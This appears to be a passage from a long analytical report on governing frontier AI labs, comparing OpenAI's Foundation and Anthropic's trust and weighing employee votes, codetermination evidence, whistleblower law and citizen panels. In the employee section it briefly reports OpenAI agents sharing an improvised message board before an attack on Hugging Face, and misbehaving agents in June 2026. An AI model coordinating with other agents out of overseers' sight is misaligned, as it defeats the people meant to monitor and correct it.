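| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with consent |
| Its own members on the company's board | Nine of eleven | None known |
| Financial stake | About a quarter of the company | None |
| Sale of the company | Needs its written approval | Advance notice, under the charter before the listing |
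| Safety decisions | Its committee can halt a release, and the company's directors must ignore profit | It can act only through directors, who must balance profit and mission |
| Changes it opposes | Other shareholders can't take away its special shares | Founders and employees can overrule it, on thezvi's reading |
| Who can enforce its purpose in court | Attorneys general | Anthropic and large, long-standing stockholders |

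OpenAI's Foundation has better legal powers than Anthropic's trust. It can fill a board seat without the consent of anyone at the company, and an elected official can sue it. But most of the people who hold the Foundation's powers would have to overrule themselves to use them. Anthropic's trustees could judge the company's conduct with fewer conflicts of interest, but they have less ability to act on their conclusions.

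OpenAI has a slightly better public record. Its safety committee has formally requested and obtained two release delays. No similar episode is public at Anthropic, although an effective trust might work mainly by choosing directors who never need correcting.

Combining the two would be better than either. The trustees would have no stake in the company and no seats on its board, but they would choose most of its directors without needing anyone's consent. They would also need the right to see test results. Neither lab seems likely to volunteer for this, since it would let a few outsiders dismiss the people who built the company.

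### What happened to Ben & Jerry's board

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when a parent company and an independent board disagree. Unilever bought the business for $326 million in 2000. The agreement created a board that chose most of its own members and had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

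The arrangement lasted about two decades without open conflict. Then in 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Under heavy political pressure, Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's board sued, a federal judge refused an injunction, and the two sides settled.

Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again in 2024, claiming that the company was stopping it from speaking about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive for supporting the brand's activism. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream division as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which introduced new rules for the board, including a nine-year limit on service. The board's long-standing chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her seat.

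Whether or not the board was right about the West Bank or Gaza, it lost because the parent company could sell part of the business, replace the chief executive and change who was eligible to serve on the board. The board had rights under a contract and could go to court over them, which is more than many overseers can do. But each of the parent company's powers could limit the board's ability to act on its stated purpose without changing that purpose.

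Anthropic's trust is better placed in one important respect, because it elects directors of the company that makes the decisions, while Ben & Jerry's board sat beneath a parent that could bypass it. The advance notice of model transfers might also help prevent a quiet sale of Anthropic's most important asset. The trust is still exposed to changes in its own rules. Ben & Jerry's mission helped sell ice cream for many years, so Unilever had a commercial reason to tolerate it. The relationship broke down when the mission became expensive. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test at Anthropic to come when its mission becomes expensive too.

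### Should trustees have the protection regulators have?

One proposal, published by the legal website Lawfare, would protect the overseers inside AI labs the way American law has protected independent agencies. Agency members typically serve long, overlapping terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause, such as neglecting their duties. These protections are meant to let them make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs.

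Bernanke has been both a governor of the Federal Reserve and a trustee at Anthropic. Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms so that they can raise interest rates when politicians would rather they didn't. His term as a trustee is one year. If a majority of the trustees wanted to avoid conflict, they could decline to reappoint a trustee who kept asking about test results. Terms of five or six years, ending at different times, would make that harder and have no downside for Anthropic.

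Giving the protection to the trustees would strengthen the trust, but giving it to the directors whom the trust elects would protect them from the trust too, and the trust would lose its main power. Staff who run safety tests probably have the best claim to protection, because managers decide their pay and can move them to other work. These staff could have a right to report directly to the trust, and managers could be required to get the trust's consent before dismissing them.

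The comparison fails because the public has no part in choosing Anthropic's trustees. The president nominates members of independent agencies and the Senate confirms them, so voters have some say in who they are. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who chose the rest. Making trustees harder to remove would protect their judgment from the company, but also from everyone else, and the public might not want such trustees to serve for 14 years. A public role in appointments would make longer terms easier to accept.

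The more serious difficulty is that Anthropic's founders and employees, whom the trust is meant to supervise, can vote to change its powers. Protection against dismissal does little if they can overrule the trust anyway. Companies regulated by a federal agency can't repeal the rules that protect it, because Congress writes them. Even a statute may not protect an agency's members, however. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies without cause, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

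A modest version still seems worth having. Anthropic could require a public explanation and a delay of several months before anyone overruled the trust, and give a court or an attorney general the right to object during that time. The founders would keep their failsafe for a trust that had gone wrong, but they would have to justify using it to people who own no shares.

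## Should employees have a vote?

Anthropic's employees and founders, voting together, can apparently overrule the trust that elects most of the company's directors. Few American companies give their staff comparable power. Giving employees a larger vote could restrain a lab from the inside, or it could add to the pressure to do whatever raises the value of their shares.

### What employees know and what they own

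Employees often see a danger before anyone else does. At OpenAI, staff noticed agents sharing an improvised message board about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers have also committed their careers to the company. They are hard to replace, as the staff revolt of November 2023 showed, so managers can't ignore them as easily as they can ignore users.

These are good reasons to listen to employees, but weaker reasons to give them votes. The OpenAI staff who linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test also advised that stopping it was not required. Engineers who are hard to replace already have influence without a vote. And an employee whose career depends on a lab will worry about the lab's survival, which is different from worrying about people outside it.

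The main objection to giving employees a vote is that they own shares in the company. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back stock from people who had joined at least two years earlier. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, they could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. Anyone who reached that limit therefore owned at least $10 million of stock before the sale. The company's valuation has since risen about eighteenfold, though each share has gained less because Anthropic has issued many new ones.

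If an engineer owns $10 million of shares and delaying a model would lower their price by 5%, the delay would cost her $500,000. Executives who aren't founders have more at stake. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has about 9.5 million shares, nearly all of them as options, according to figures in Financial Express. A 5% fall from the offer price of $83 would cost him about $39 million.

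But Hart and Zingales's argument for letting shareholders vote on company policy applies to employees too. If the engineer's vote has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, voting for the delay costs her only $500 on average, so employees might vote more conscientiously in a secret ballot than their shareholdings would predict. An employee on the board would expect to lose far more by voting for the delay, because her single vote could easily decide the result.

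A stock market listing may also make employees' finances less dependent on the share price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* points out that going public could let employees sell equity they have earned. Those who sell have more financial freedom to act independently, but also to leave the company.

Even if employees voted unselfishly, they would not be representative of the public. At Anthropic, the electorate would have been about 5,300 people in September 2026, according to thezvi. People who think nobody should build frontier AI mostly don't apply for jobs there, and employees who lose faith in the management tend to resign. Those who remain have in effect been selected for broad agreement with the company's strategy.

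The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* favours more power for employees, including worker-run committees, but acknowledges that large rewards for a small elite make employees unreliable guardians of the public interest. It says any system should include support and quality-assurance staff as well as star engineers. That would help, because people with less stock have less to lose from caution, but they would still be voting on the future of their own employer.

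### How German codetermination works

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some of a company's directors. Germany has the best-known version. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints the managers, monitors them and approves certain major decisions. Employees elect some of the supervisory board's members.

| Type of company | Employees' share of the supervisory board | What happens if the votes are tied |
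|---|---|---|
| 500 employees or fewer | Usually none | No special rule for employees |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders' representatives can outvote the employees' |
| More than 2,000 employees | One half | The chair gets a second vote |
| Coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | One half | An additional neutral member decides |

The one-half share in the third row is often called "near-parity" because the shareholders have the final say. The board first tries to elect a chair by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose the deputy. If a board vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair can cast an extra vote.

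If all of Anthropic's staff worked in Germany and the company took a German legal form, its supervisory board would have six employee representatives and six shareholder representatives. If only the employees' representatives wanted to delay a model, the chair's second vote would defeat the delay by seven votes to six. If one of the shareholders' representatives joined them, the delay would pass by seven to five. Near-parity therefore gives employees real power only when the shareholders' representatives disagree.

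The six employee representatives might also disagree with one another, since two would be nominated by trade unions, one would be a senior executive and three would be ordinary staff. Management makes day-to-day decisions, so the board would vote on a model's release only if the company's rules required its approval.

### What happened when workers joined boards

Critics long predicted that codetermination would discourage investment, because once owners had paid for a factory, workers with power on the board could demand a larger share of its earnings. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a change in German law. Stock corporations founded after 10 August 1994 no longer had to reserve a third of board seats for workers if they had fewer than 500 employees. Slightly older corporations of the same size generally had to keep their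 worker directors.

The economists compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. To account for other differences between older and younger companies, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. The corporations with worker directors invested more and had roughly 40% or more additional fixed capital in the main estimates, though the margins of error were wide. They outsourced less of their work and did not pay comparable workers more. The study found no clear effect on profits.

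Finland gave workers a weaker right in 1991. Companies with at least 150 employees had to let workers send representatives to the board or another management body, where they typically held about a fifth of the seats. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared these companies with smaller ones before and after the law took effect. Productivity, company survival and capital per worker rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay and working conditions improved little if at all.

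An earlier study, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), was much less favourable. It found that among large listed German companies around 1990, those with near-parity boards traded at a 31% discount to those where employees had a third of the seats. Gorton and Schmid thought employee representatives had used their power to keep more staff than the business needed.

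These results conflict less than they seem to. Gorton and Schmid compared half of the seats with a third, while the 1994 reform allows a comparison between a third and none. Employees with a third of the seats can speak and read the board's papers, but the shareholders' representatives can outvote them. With half, employees can make deals when the shareholders' representatives are divided, so it is plausible that only the larger share costs investors much.

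The methods differ as well. Near-parity applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, so Gorton and Schmid had to separate its effect from the effects of company size and everything related to size. The 1994 reform provides better evidence because companies founded a few months before it differ little in other ways from those founded a few months after. But it covers small corporations, and it can't show what near-parity would do at a lab with thousands of staff.

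The studies also measured different things. A lower share price can mean the company wastes money, or it can mean money has moved from shareholders to workers. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018), by E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider, found some transfer to workers. When an industry was in trouble, skilled employees at near-parity companies were less likely to lose their jobs, and in exchange they accepted wages about 3.3% lower. Unskilled workers got no such protection, so the representatives seem to have helped some groups of employees more than others.

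None of these studies measured harm to people outside the company. In the closest research, Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) found that German companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to adopt measures such as targets for cutting emissions. But adopting a target does not show that emissions fell, and companies with strong unions may differ in other ways that could explain the result.

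Employee representation did not prevent fraud at Volkswagen. Employees' representatives held ten of the 20 seats on its supervisory board while the company was installing software in about 11 million cars to cheat emissions tests. Some of Volkswagen's own engineers knew about it. *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), by Charles Elson and co-authors, argued that the employees' representatives cared mainly about jobs and were poor monitors of management. But Fiat Chrysler, which had no employee representatives on its board, also paid to settle American claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions, so employee representation probably didn't cause the fraud at Volkswagen.

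Most German workers also live on wages, so this evidence may not carry over to lab staff with large shareholdings.

### Anthropic's shares for employees

American companies that want to give staff more votes have usually done so through stock. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, created employee shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021, and the Collective Intelligence Project recommends this structure as a model. The drawback is that employees with the most money at stake also get the most votes.

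According to Anthropic's registration statement, its Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders, carry no economic rights, and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". On thezvi's reading, these include overruling the trust. Voting power depends on the stock that employees have pledged to charity, not the stock they keep.

So an early engineer who has pledged 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, gets roughly 100 times the votes of a colleague who has pledged 1,000. Someone who has pledged nothing gets few votes or none. This reduces the conflict of interest, because stock that an employee has given away can't make her rich. It doesn't remove the conflict, since she may have kept just as much for herself, and the charities she supports will also want a high share price. The scheme also gives the least influence to recent recruits and support staff, who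 have little stock to pledge.

How these votes would break a tie is less certain. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (September 2026), published before the registration statement was public, relayed a report by The Information that the employee shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. That report relied on unnamed sources and did not specify the issues.

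Employees don't appear to settle disagreements among the founders over the founders' own 50.1% of the general vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. For example, if three founders supported a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, a 60 to 40 vote in favour by Class A holders would decide the matter. An employee tie-break would therefore have to apply to disputes between groups. For instance, if the founders wanted to reduce the trust's powers and the trust objected, employees might decide who won. That would fit thezvi's account, but the term "tie-breaker" comes only from the September report.

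Employees can lose these votes through no action of their own, because Class E expires when the founders' special share does. The process begins once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic takes back the founders' share without payment 450 days later. Employees would therefore keep their votes for about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three. By the time they lost this formal power to help overrule the trust, most of the founders, who are the people most likely to ask them to use it, would have left.

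An individual's independence depends on whether she keeps her Class E shares if she resigns or Anthropic dismisses her. If she doesn't, managers can change the electorate by choosing whom to dismiss. The shares would be a better check on the founders if the ballot were secret and nobody could lose votes during a dispute.

### What staff have changed without votes

Employees influenced AI companies long before any of them had special shares. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and employees had no power to prevent this.

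#### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he estimated the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

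Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. Within days the company released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. This clear victory came from one person who was willing to lose a fortune and a journalist who could obtain the documents.

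#### The "right to warn" letter

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn* argues that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

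The letter's signatories asked AI companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had already dropped its harshest exit terms, so the letter didn't cause that change. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns after the letter. The letter's larger effect was probably to give lawmakers a clear description of the gap in the law, although California was already considering whistleblower protections in an earlier AI bill.

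#### California's SB 53

SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, closes part of that gap. A frontier lab may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. This protection applies even if the lab has broken no law. It also covers reports of violations of SB 53 itself. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate.

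Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform their directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds data-centre software and discovers a danger may have to rely on older laws about reporting illegal conduct. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Someone at OpenAI who had reported the misbehaving agents in June 2026 might have struggled to show that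 the danger was that large. The law also gives no new protection to people who go to the press, which was the signatories' last resort.

SB 53 lets an employee bring her own case about retaliation without owning any shares, a right that company law does not give her. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* finds that employees have an exceptionally limited ability to enforce directors' duties, even though several countries now have statutes that mention employees' interests.

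In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would go further by protecting people, including contractors, who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of law.

#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, AI company employees published another open letter, about the speed of AI development. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay whose title used wording similar to the letter's. Anthropic's registration statement in October was more guarded. thezvi interprets it to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

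It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The attack on Hugging Face in the same month gave every lab a separate reason to invite inspectors. At most, the letter helped make it respectable for an AI executive to support slowing down in public. It did not commit any lab to slowing down alone. A vote of Anthropic's employees might not have done so either, because many people who want the whole industry to slow down don't want their own company to fall behind.

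### Voters, informants or objectors

Usually only a few people know about a danger. If 50 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees understood a worrying test result, they would have less than 1% of the votes in a ballot with one vote per employee. They could try to persuade their colleagues, but they might not have time before the release, and they might have to reveal secrets. A right to take the result to someone who can act on it would help them and the public more than a vote would.

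So employees are most useful to outsiders as sources of information, and those who object need protection. Letting staff elect one or two directors can help, because these directors would see the board's papers and could tell the other directors what managers had left out. The German and Finnish studies suggest that a minority of this size does little harm to a business, and that better communication explains some of the benefits. The ballot should be secret, and senior managers should not vote or stand as candidates. Each voter should have one vote, because votes in proportion to stock would mostly reproduce the shareholders' interests.

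The case for giving employees half the board or a veto over an independent overseer is weaker. A workforce that cares about safety could use that power to block a reckless chief executive, but employees could also block a cautious one, and nobody outside the company could vote them out.

Protection for objectors needs to cover money as well as jobs. Even at a lab that obeys SB 53, an engineer who resigns in protest could forfeit millions of dollars in unvested shares. Labs could promise that anyone who reports a serious danger through a recognised channel, and then leaves because of it, will keep the shares due to vest over the following year. Some people would invent a safety concern when they left, so an independent person would have to check that the report was genuine and came before the resignation. This arrangement would be a small expense for a company that already pays its staff millions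 of dollars to stay.

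## Can users and the public take part in a lab's decisions?

Employees can warn people about a danger, but they have no special right to decide how much danger others should accept. Users and the wider public have a better claim to that right, though they are different groups. Unhappy users can usually switch to a rival's chatbot, but switching won't protect someone whose savings a criminal steals with a cloned voice. Giving users what they want, such as a voice tool without identity checks, may even leave that person worse off.

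The two groups' opinions differ as well. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, carried out in late 2025. About 6% of them used AI every day both at work and in private life. These heavy users trusted AI companies more than other people did and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. They were about as likely as Americans overall to want government involvement (74% against 71%). So a lab that consulted only its heaviest users would be misled about how fast the public wants AI to develop, though it would get a fair picture of public support for government involvement.

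### When Facebook let its users vote

Facebook gave its users a vote in 2009, after many objected to new terms of service. If a proposed change to its main policies attracted more than 7,000 comments, users would vote on it. The result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New terms of service, April 2009 | About 666,000 | 200 million | 74% in favour | Adopted them |
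| New privacy policy, June 2012 | About 343,000 | 900 million | 87% preferred the old one | Adopted it anyway |
| Ending the votes, December 2012 | About 669,000 | 1 billion | 88% against | Ended them |

Turnout never reached 0.5 percent. For users to keep their right to vote, 300 million of them would have had to take part, more than twice the number of people who had voted in the American presidential election a month earlier.

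The low turnout is poor evidence that users don't care how a company treats them. Many probably never noticed the votes, and those who did could see that 30% was out of reach. The rule also meant that Facebook could lose the vote and still do what it wanted if most users didn't take part. But dropping the threshold would have let a few hundred thousand enthusiasts decide for a billion people. A lab that tried the same thing today would also have to deal with fake accounts run by AI agents.

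### What companies have asked the public since

AI companies have mostly consulted samples of people instead of holding votes. Meta's community forums, run with Stanford University, use deliberative polling. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to learn about the subject.

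| Exercise | Who took part | What the company asked | What it did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Which principles should guide chatbots? | Published them to "complement" other advice |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | Trained an experimental model on them |
| Meta, October 2024 | 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How should AI agents personalise their help and interact with users? | Published them |
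| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four chatbot answers is best? | Changed some of its rules |
| Meta and five other companies, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? | Published them |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | 51,993 Americans | What do you hope, fear and want done about AI? | Published them in June 2026 |

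For the 2023 forum, YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of adults, according to MediaPost. For *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), Chang, Ciesla and colleagues also surveyed 1,108 people who had not joined the discussions, to separate the effect of deliberating from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. The research design was good, but nothing obliged Meta to act on the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as an addition to what the company hears from experts and other stakeholders. The industry-wide forum of 2025 brought in Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, but the public's role was still to give feedback.

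Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on public input. Participants proposed and voted on more than 1,000 short statements, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, combined into a list of principles. About half of the ideas matched the constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude. The model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. Anthropic kept the model as an experiment, but later added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution because of this work.

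That year, OpenAI instead gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. It said at the start that the results would not bind its decisions, at least for now.

Two years later, OpenAI ran its own exercise. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers, with help from AI, turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected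 the rest.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI chose the prompts and its ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. The company also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledges that it is less likely to accept public proposals about its most fundamental rules. OpenAI still lists this work among the ways to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, an ambitious aim for a consultation that the company can ignore.

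In *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026), Anthropic asks anyone to send in questions about AI and promises to report publicly on what it does in response. This lets people raise subjects the company might have avoided, but those who write in won't be a representative group.

None of these exercises let people decide whether a lab should train or release a particular model. That might bother them, because only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts. The sampling error was 0.6 percentage points, so the survey doesn't need repeating. A lab that takes the result seriously would have to let others make some of its decisions.

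### How a citizens' panel would choose a director

The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that labs set up a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a seat on the company's board. A simpler version would let a randomly selected panel of citizens choose one director. It might work like this:

1. The lab issues one share that pays nothing and elects one director. A small trust holds the share and must vote as the panel decides. Anthropic's trust already elects directors through a share of this kind.
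2. An independent organisation invites 20,000 people chosen at random. If 4% accept, it has 800 volunteers.
3. A second lottery picks 101 of them so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, education, region and use of AI. Employees of AI companies and people with large holdings of AI shares can't take part.
4. The panel spends two weekends learning what directors do and where people disagree about the lab. The lab picks some of the speakers and its critics pick others.
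5. The panel agrees on the qualities it wants. Recruiters who work for the trust find six suitable candidates, and the panel interviews them in public.
6. The members rank the candidates in a secret ballot.
7. The winner serves for three years and answers questions from a new panel each year. That panel can tell the trust to remove the director.

A larger random panel is more likely to make the choice the public would make. If 60% of the public would prefer one of two finalists after hearing from both, a majority of a randomly selected panel of 101 would make the same choice about 98% of the time, compared with about 75% for a panel of 11. This is why a small random sample can represent people better than 669,000 volunteers. The calculation assumes that people who accept the invitation think like those who refuse, which is never quite true. The second lottery can correct for education or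 age, but not for how much free time people have or how strongly they feel about AI.

Like a director elected by employees, the new director could see the board's papers and question managers, but she couldn't delay a model on her own. She would have more power at Anthropic if the panel could fill the seventh seat whenever the trust and the board's nominating committee fail to agree on someone, because whoever holds that seat can decide disputes between the trust's directors and the founders' directors.

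### Could users own a lab?

In a consumer cooperative, customers own the business and usually have one vote each, however much they spend. The Collective Intelligence Project cites two companies that began with a related structure. Visa originally belonged to the banks that used its payment network, and the Associated Press to the newspapers that used its reports. Sharing ownership with rivals helped members trust a service that no single member controlled.

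The owners in both cases were businesses that knew the trade and wanted much the same thing from it. Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that customer ownership works best in such cases, because owners with different interests find it harder to reach decisions together. A chatbot's users have less in common, since they include schoolchildren, law firms and armies.

Money is an even bigger obstacle. OpenAI might use up $85 billion of cash in 2028, according to the forecast reported in May 2026. To cover that, 100 million users would each have to pay $850 that year, on top of any subscription. The lab could borrow or sell shares instead, but lenders and investors would then want some control. Visa itself eventually became investor-owned. Existing shareholders are also unlikely to help. In 2017, less than 5% of the votes at Twitter's annual meeting supported a proposal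 just to study selling the company to its users.

User ownership looks more practical for companies that build on a lab's models than for the lab itself. Hospitals, for example, could jointly own a company that adapts a model for medical use, and they would have more bargaining power with the lab than each would alone. But even a lab owned entirely by its users would have a reason to put their convenience ahead of other people's safety.

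### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

An outside body could also make some decisions itself instead of choosing a director. Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, is the best-known example. If Meta removes someone's Facebook post, that person can appeal to the board, and Meta has promised to restore the post if the board rules in the user's favor.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the structure of Meta's Oversight Board. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which has contracts with the board's members. A committee of existing members picks new ones, who serve for three years and can renew twice. Paying through a trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a ruling it dislikes. When the paper came out, this was the only ethics board at a technology company that could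 make binding decisions.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the board's recommendations about general policy, so it can still change the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised it for acting hastily, but could not reverse either change.

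Boards with only an advisory role have done worse. Google closed its AI ethics council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests about some of its members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. Axon suspended the project, so a mass resignation can change a company's decision, but board members can usually resign only once.

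A frontier lab could give an outside board the final say on releasing any model that crosses a defined danger threshold. This would be harder than ruling on posts, because a lab can't recover published model weights the way Meta can restore a post. The Oversight Board may take up to 90 days over an ordinary case, and the lab in the earlier example expected to earn $400 million in roughly the first 90 days after releasing a model that could help criminals attack hospitals. The contract would therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the board misses it. If the lab could then release the model, its managers would gain by giving the board information late. If the lab had to keep waiting, the board could block a model without explaining why.

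Schuett and colleagues also note that an outside board can't physically make a company obey, and that the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores it is liability for breach of contract. A lab that expected to earn $400 million by ignoring the board might pay a $100 million penalty to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project mentions a stronger tool, a "golden share" that would give an outside organisation the right to stop specific violations of the company's mission. It would be harder for a company to pay to override a veto in its charter, because a court could treat a decision that ignored the veto as invalid.

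### Expertise, secrecy and capture

Ordinary citizens don't understand AI well enough to decide many questions, so a panel shouldn't decide, say, how many engineers a cybersecurity test needs. OpenAI's participants, for instance, compared chatbot answers without having to weigh the wider consequences of a permissive rule, such as large-scale political manipulation. But choosing a director is closer to what jurors do when they decide which expert witness to believe. It also largely deals with secrecy, because the director will see model weights and unpublished test results, so panel members don't need to.

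Capture is the more serious worry, because a company that pays for a panel can influence its questions, speakers and briefing materials. For a Meta forum in November 2025, Stanford built a chatbot that would answer participants' questions only from the forum's own briefing. This keeps out rumours, but gives great influence to whoever writes the briefing. After Meta's 2023 forum, the proportion of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. These percentages don't show whether participants learned something true or heard a favourable selection of facts.

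Random selection gives some protection, because nobody knows whom to lobby until the panel meets. For more than 500 years, Venice used several rounds of lotteries among its nobles to help choose its ruler, partly to stop powerful families from fixing the result. A lab could further protect the panel by paying for several panels in advance and letting someone else choose the organiser. The director remains easier to capture than the panel because she will spend three years among the company's executives, so she should be paid a fixed salary rather than shares.

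It is much harder to say which country's public the panel should represent. If Anthropic wanted a panel of 101 people to resemble humanity, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The American government would probably object, and Chinese citizens might not feel free to disagree with their own government. A panel drawn only from the United States would be easier to organise but would leave out most of the people the lab's mission mentions. OpenAI's 2025 sample covered 19 countries, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States and all of them had to read English.

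Separate panels in several countries, each taking a turn to choose the director, seem the least bad answer. They would still leave out most of the world, and a lab shouldn't call the director they choose humanity's representative. But the people who choose directors now are a much smaller and richer group, so a panel would not have to be perfectly representative to be an improvement.

### Does a share of the money give anyone a say?

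Some proposals would give the public part of a lab's profits and leave control where it is. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, asks AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are enormous compared with the world economy. One illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company gives away |
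|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output were $100 trillion a year, a lab with a profit of $90 billion would give nothing. One with a profit of $2 trillion would give $9 billion from the second band and $200 billion from the third. The idea is that a lab expects to give up little by making such a promise early, while nobody knows which company, if any, will win. The profit caps that OpenAI abandoned in 2025 had a similar purpose, and their removal shows that a company may change its promise once a fortune looks likely. A lab could also keep its profits below the threshold for years by spending everything on computing power.

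Anthropic has pledged shares instead of future profits. On 18 October 2026 it announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its stock if shareholders approve. That stake would be worth about $55 billion at the company's valuation of about $1.1 trillion when it went public. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the money might go to traditional nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", and that Anthropic gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address.

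Anthropic says the fund's stake is structured to increase as the company grows. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund could get another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but the board would decide whether to grant them. Anthropic hadn't disclosed the baseline. If it were $1 trillion and the company reached $1.5 trillion, the fund could own 7%, worth $105 billion, if the board granted the extra shares, or 5%, worth $75 billion, if it didn't.

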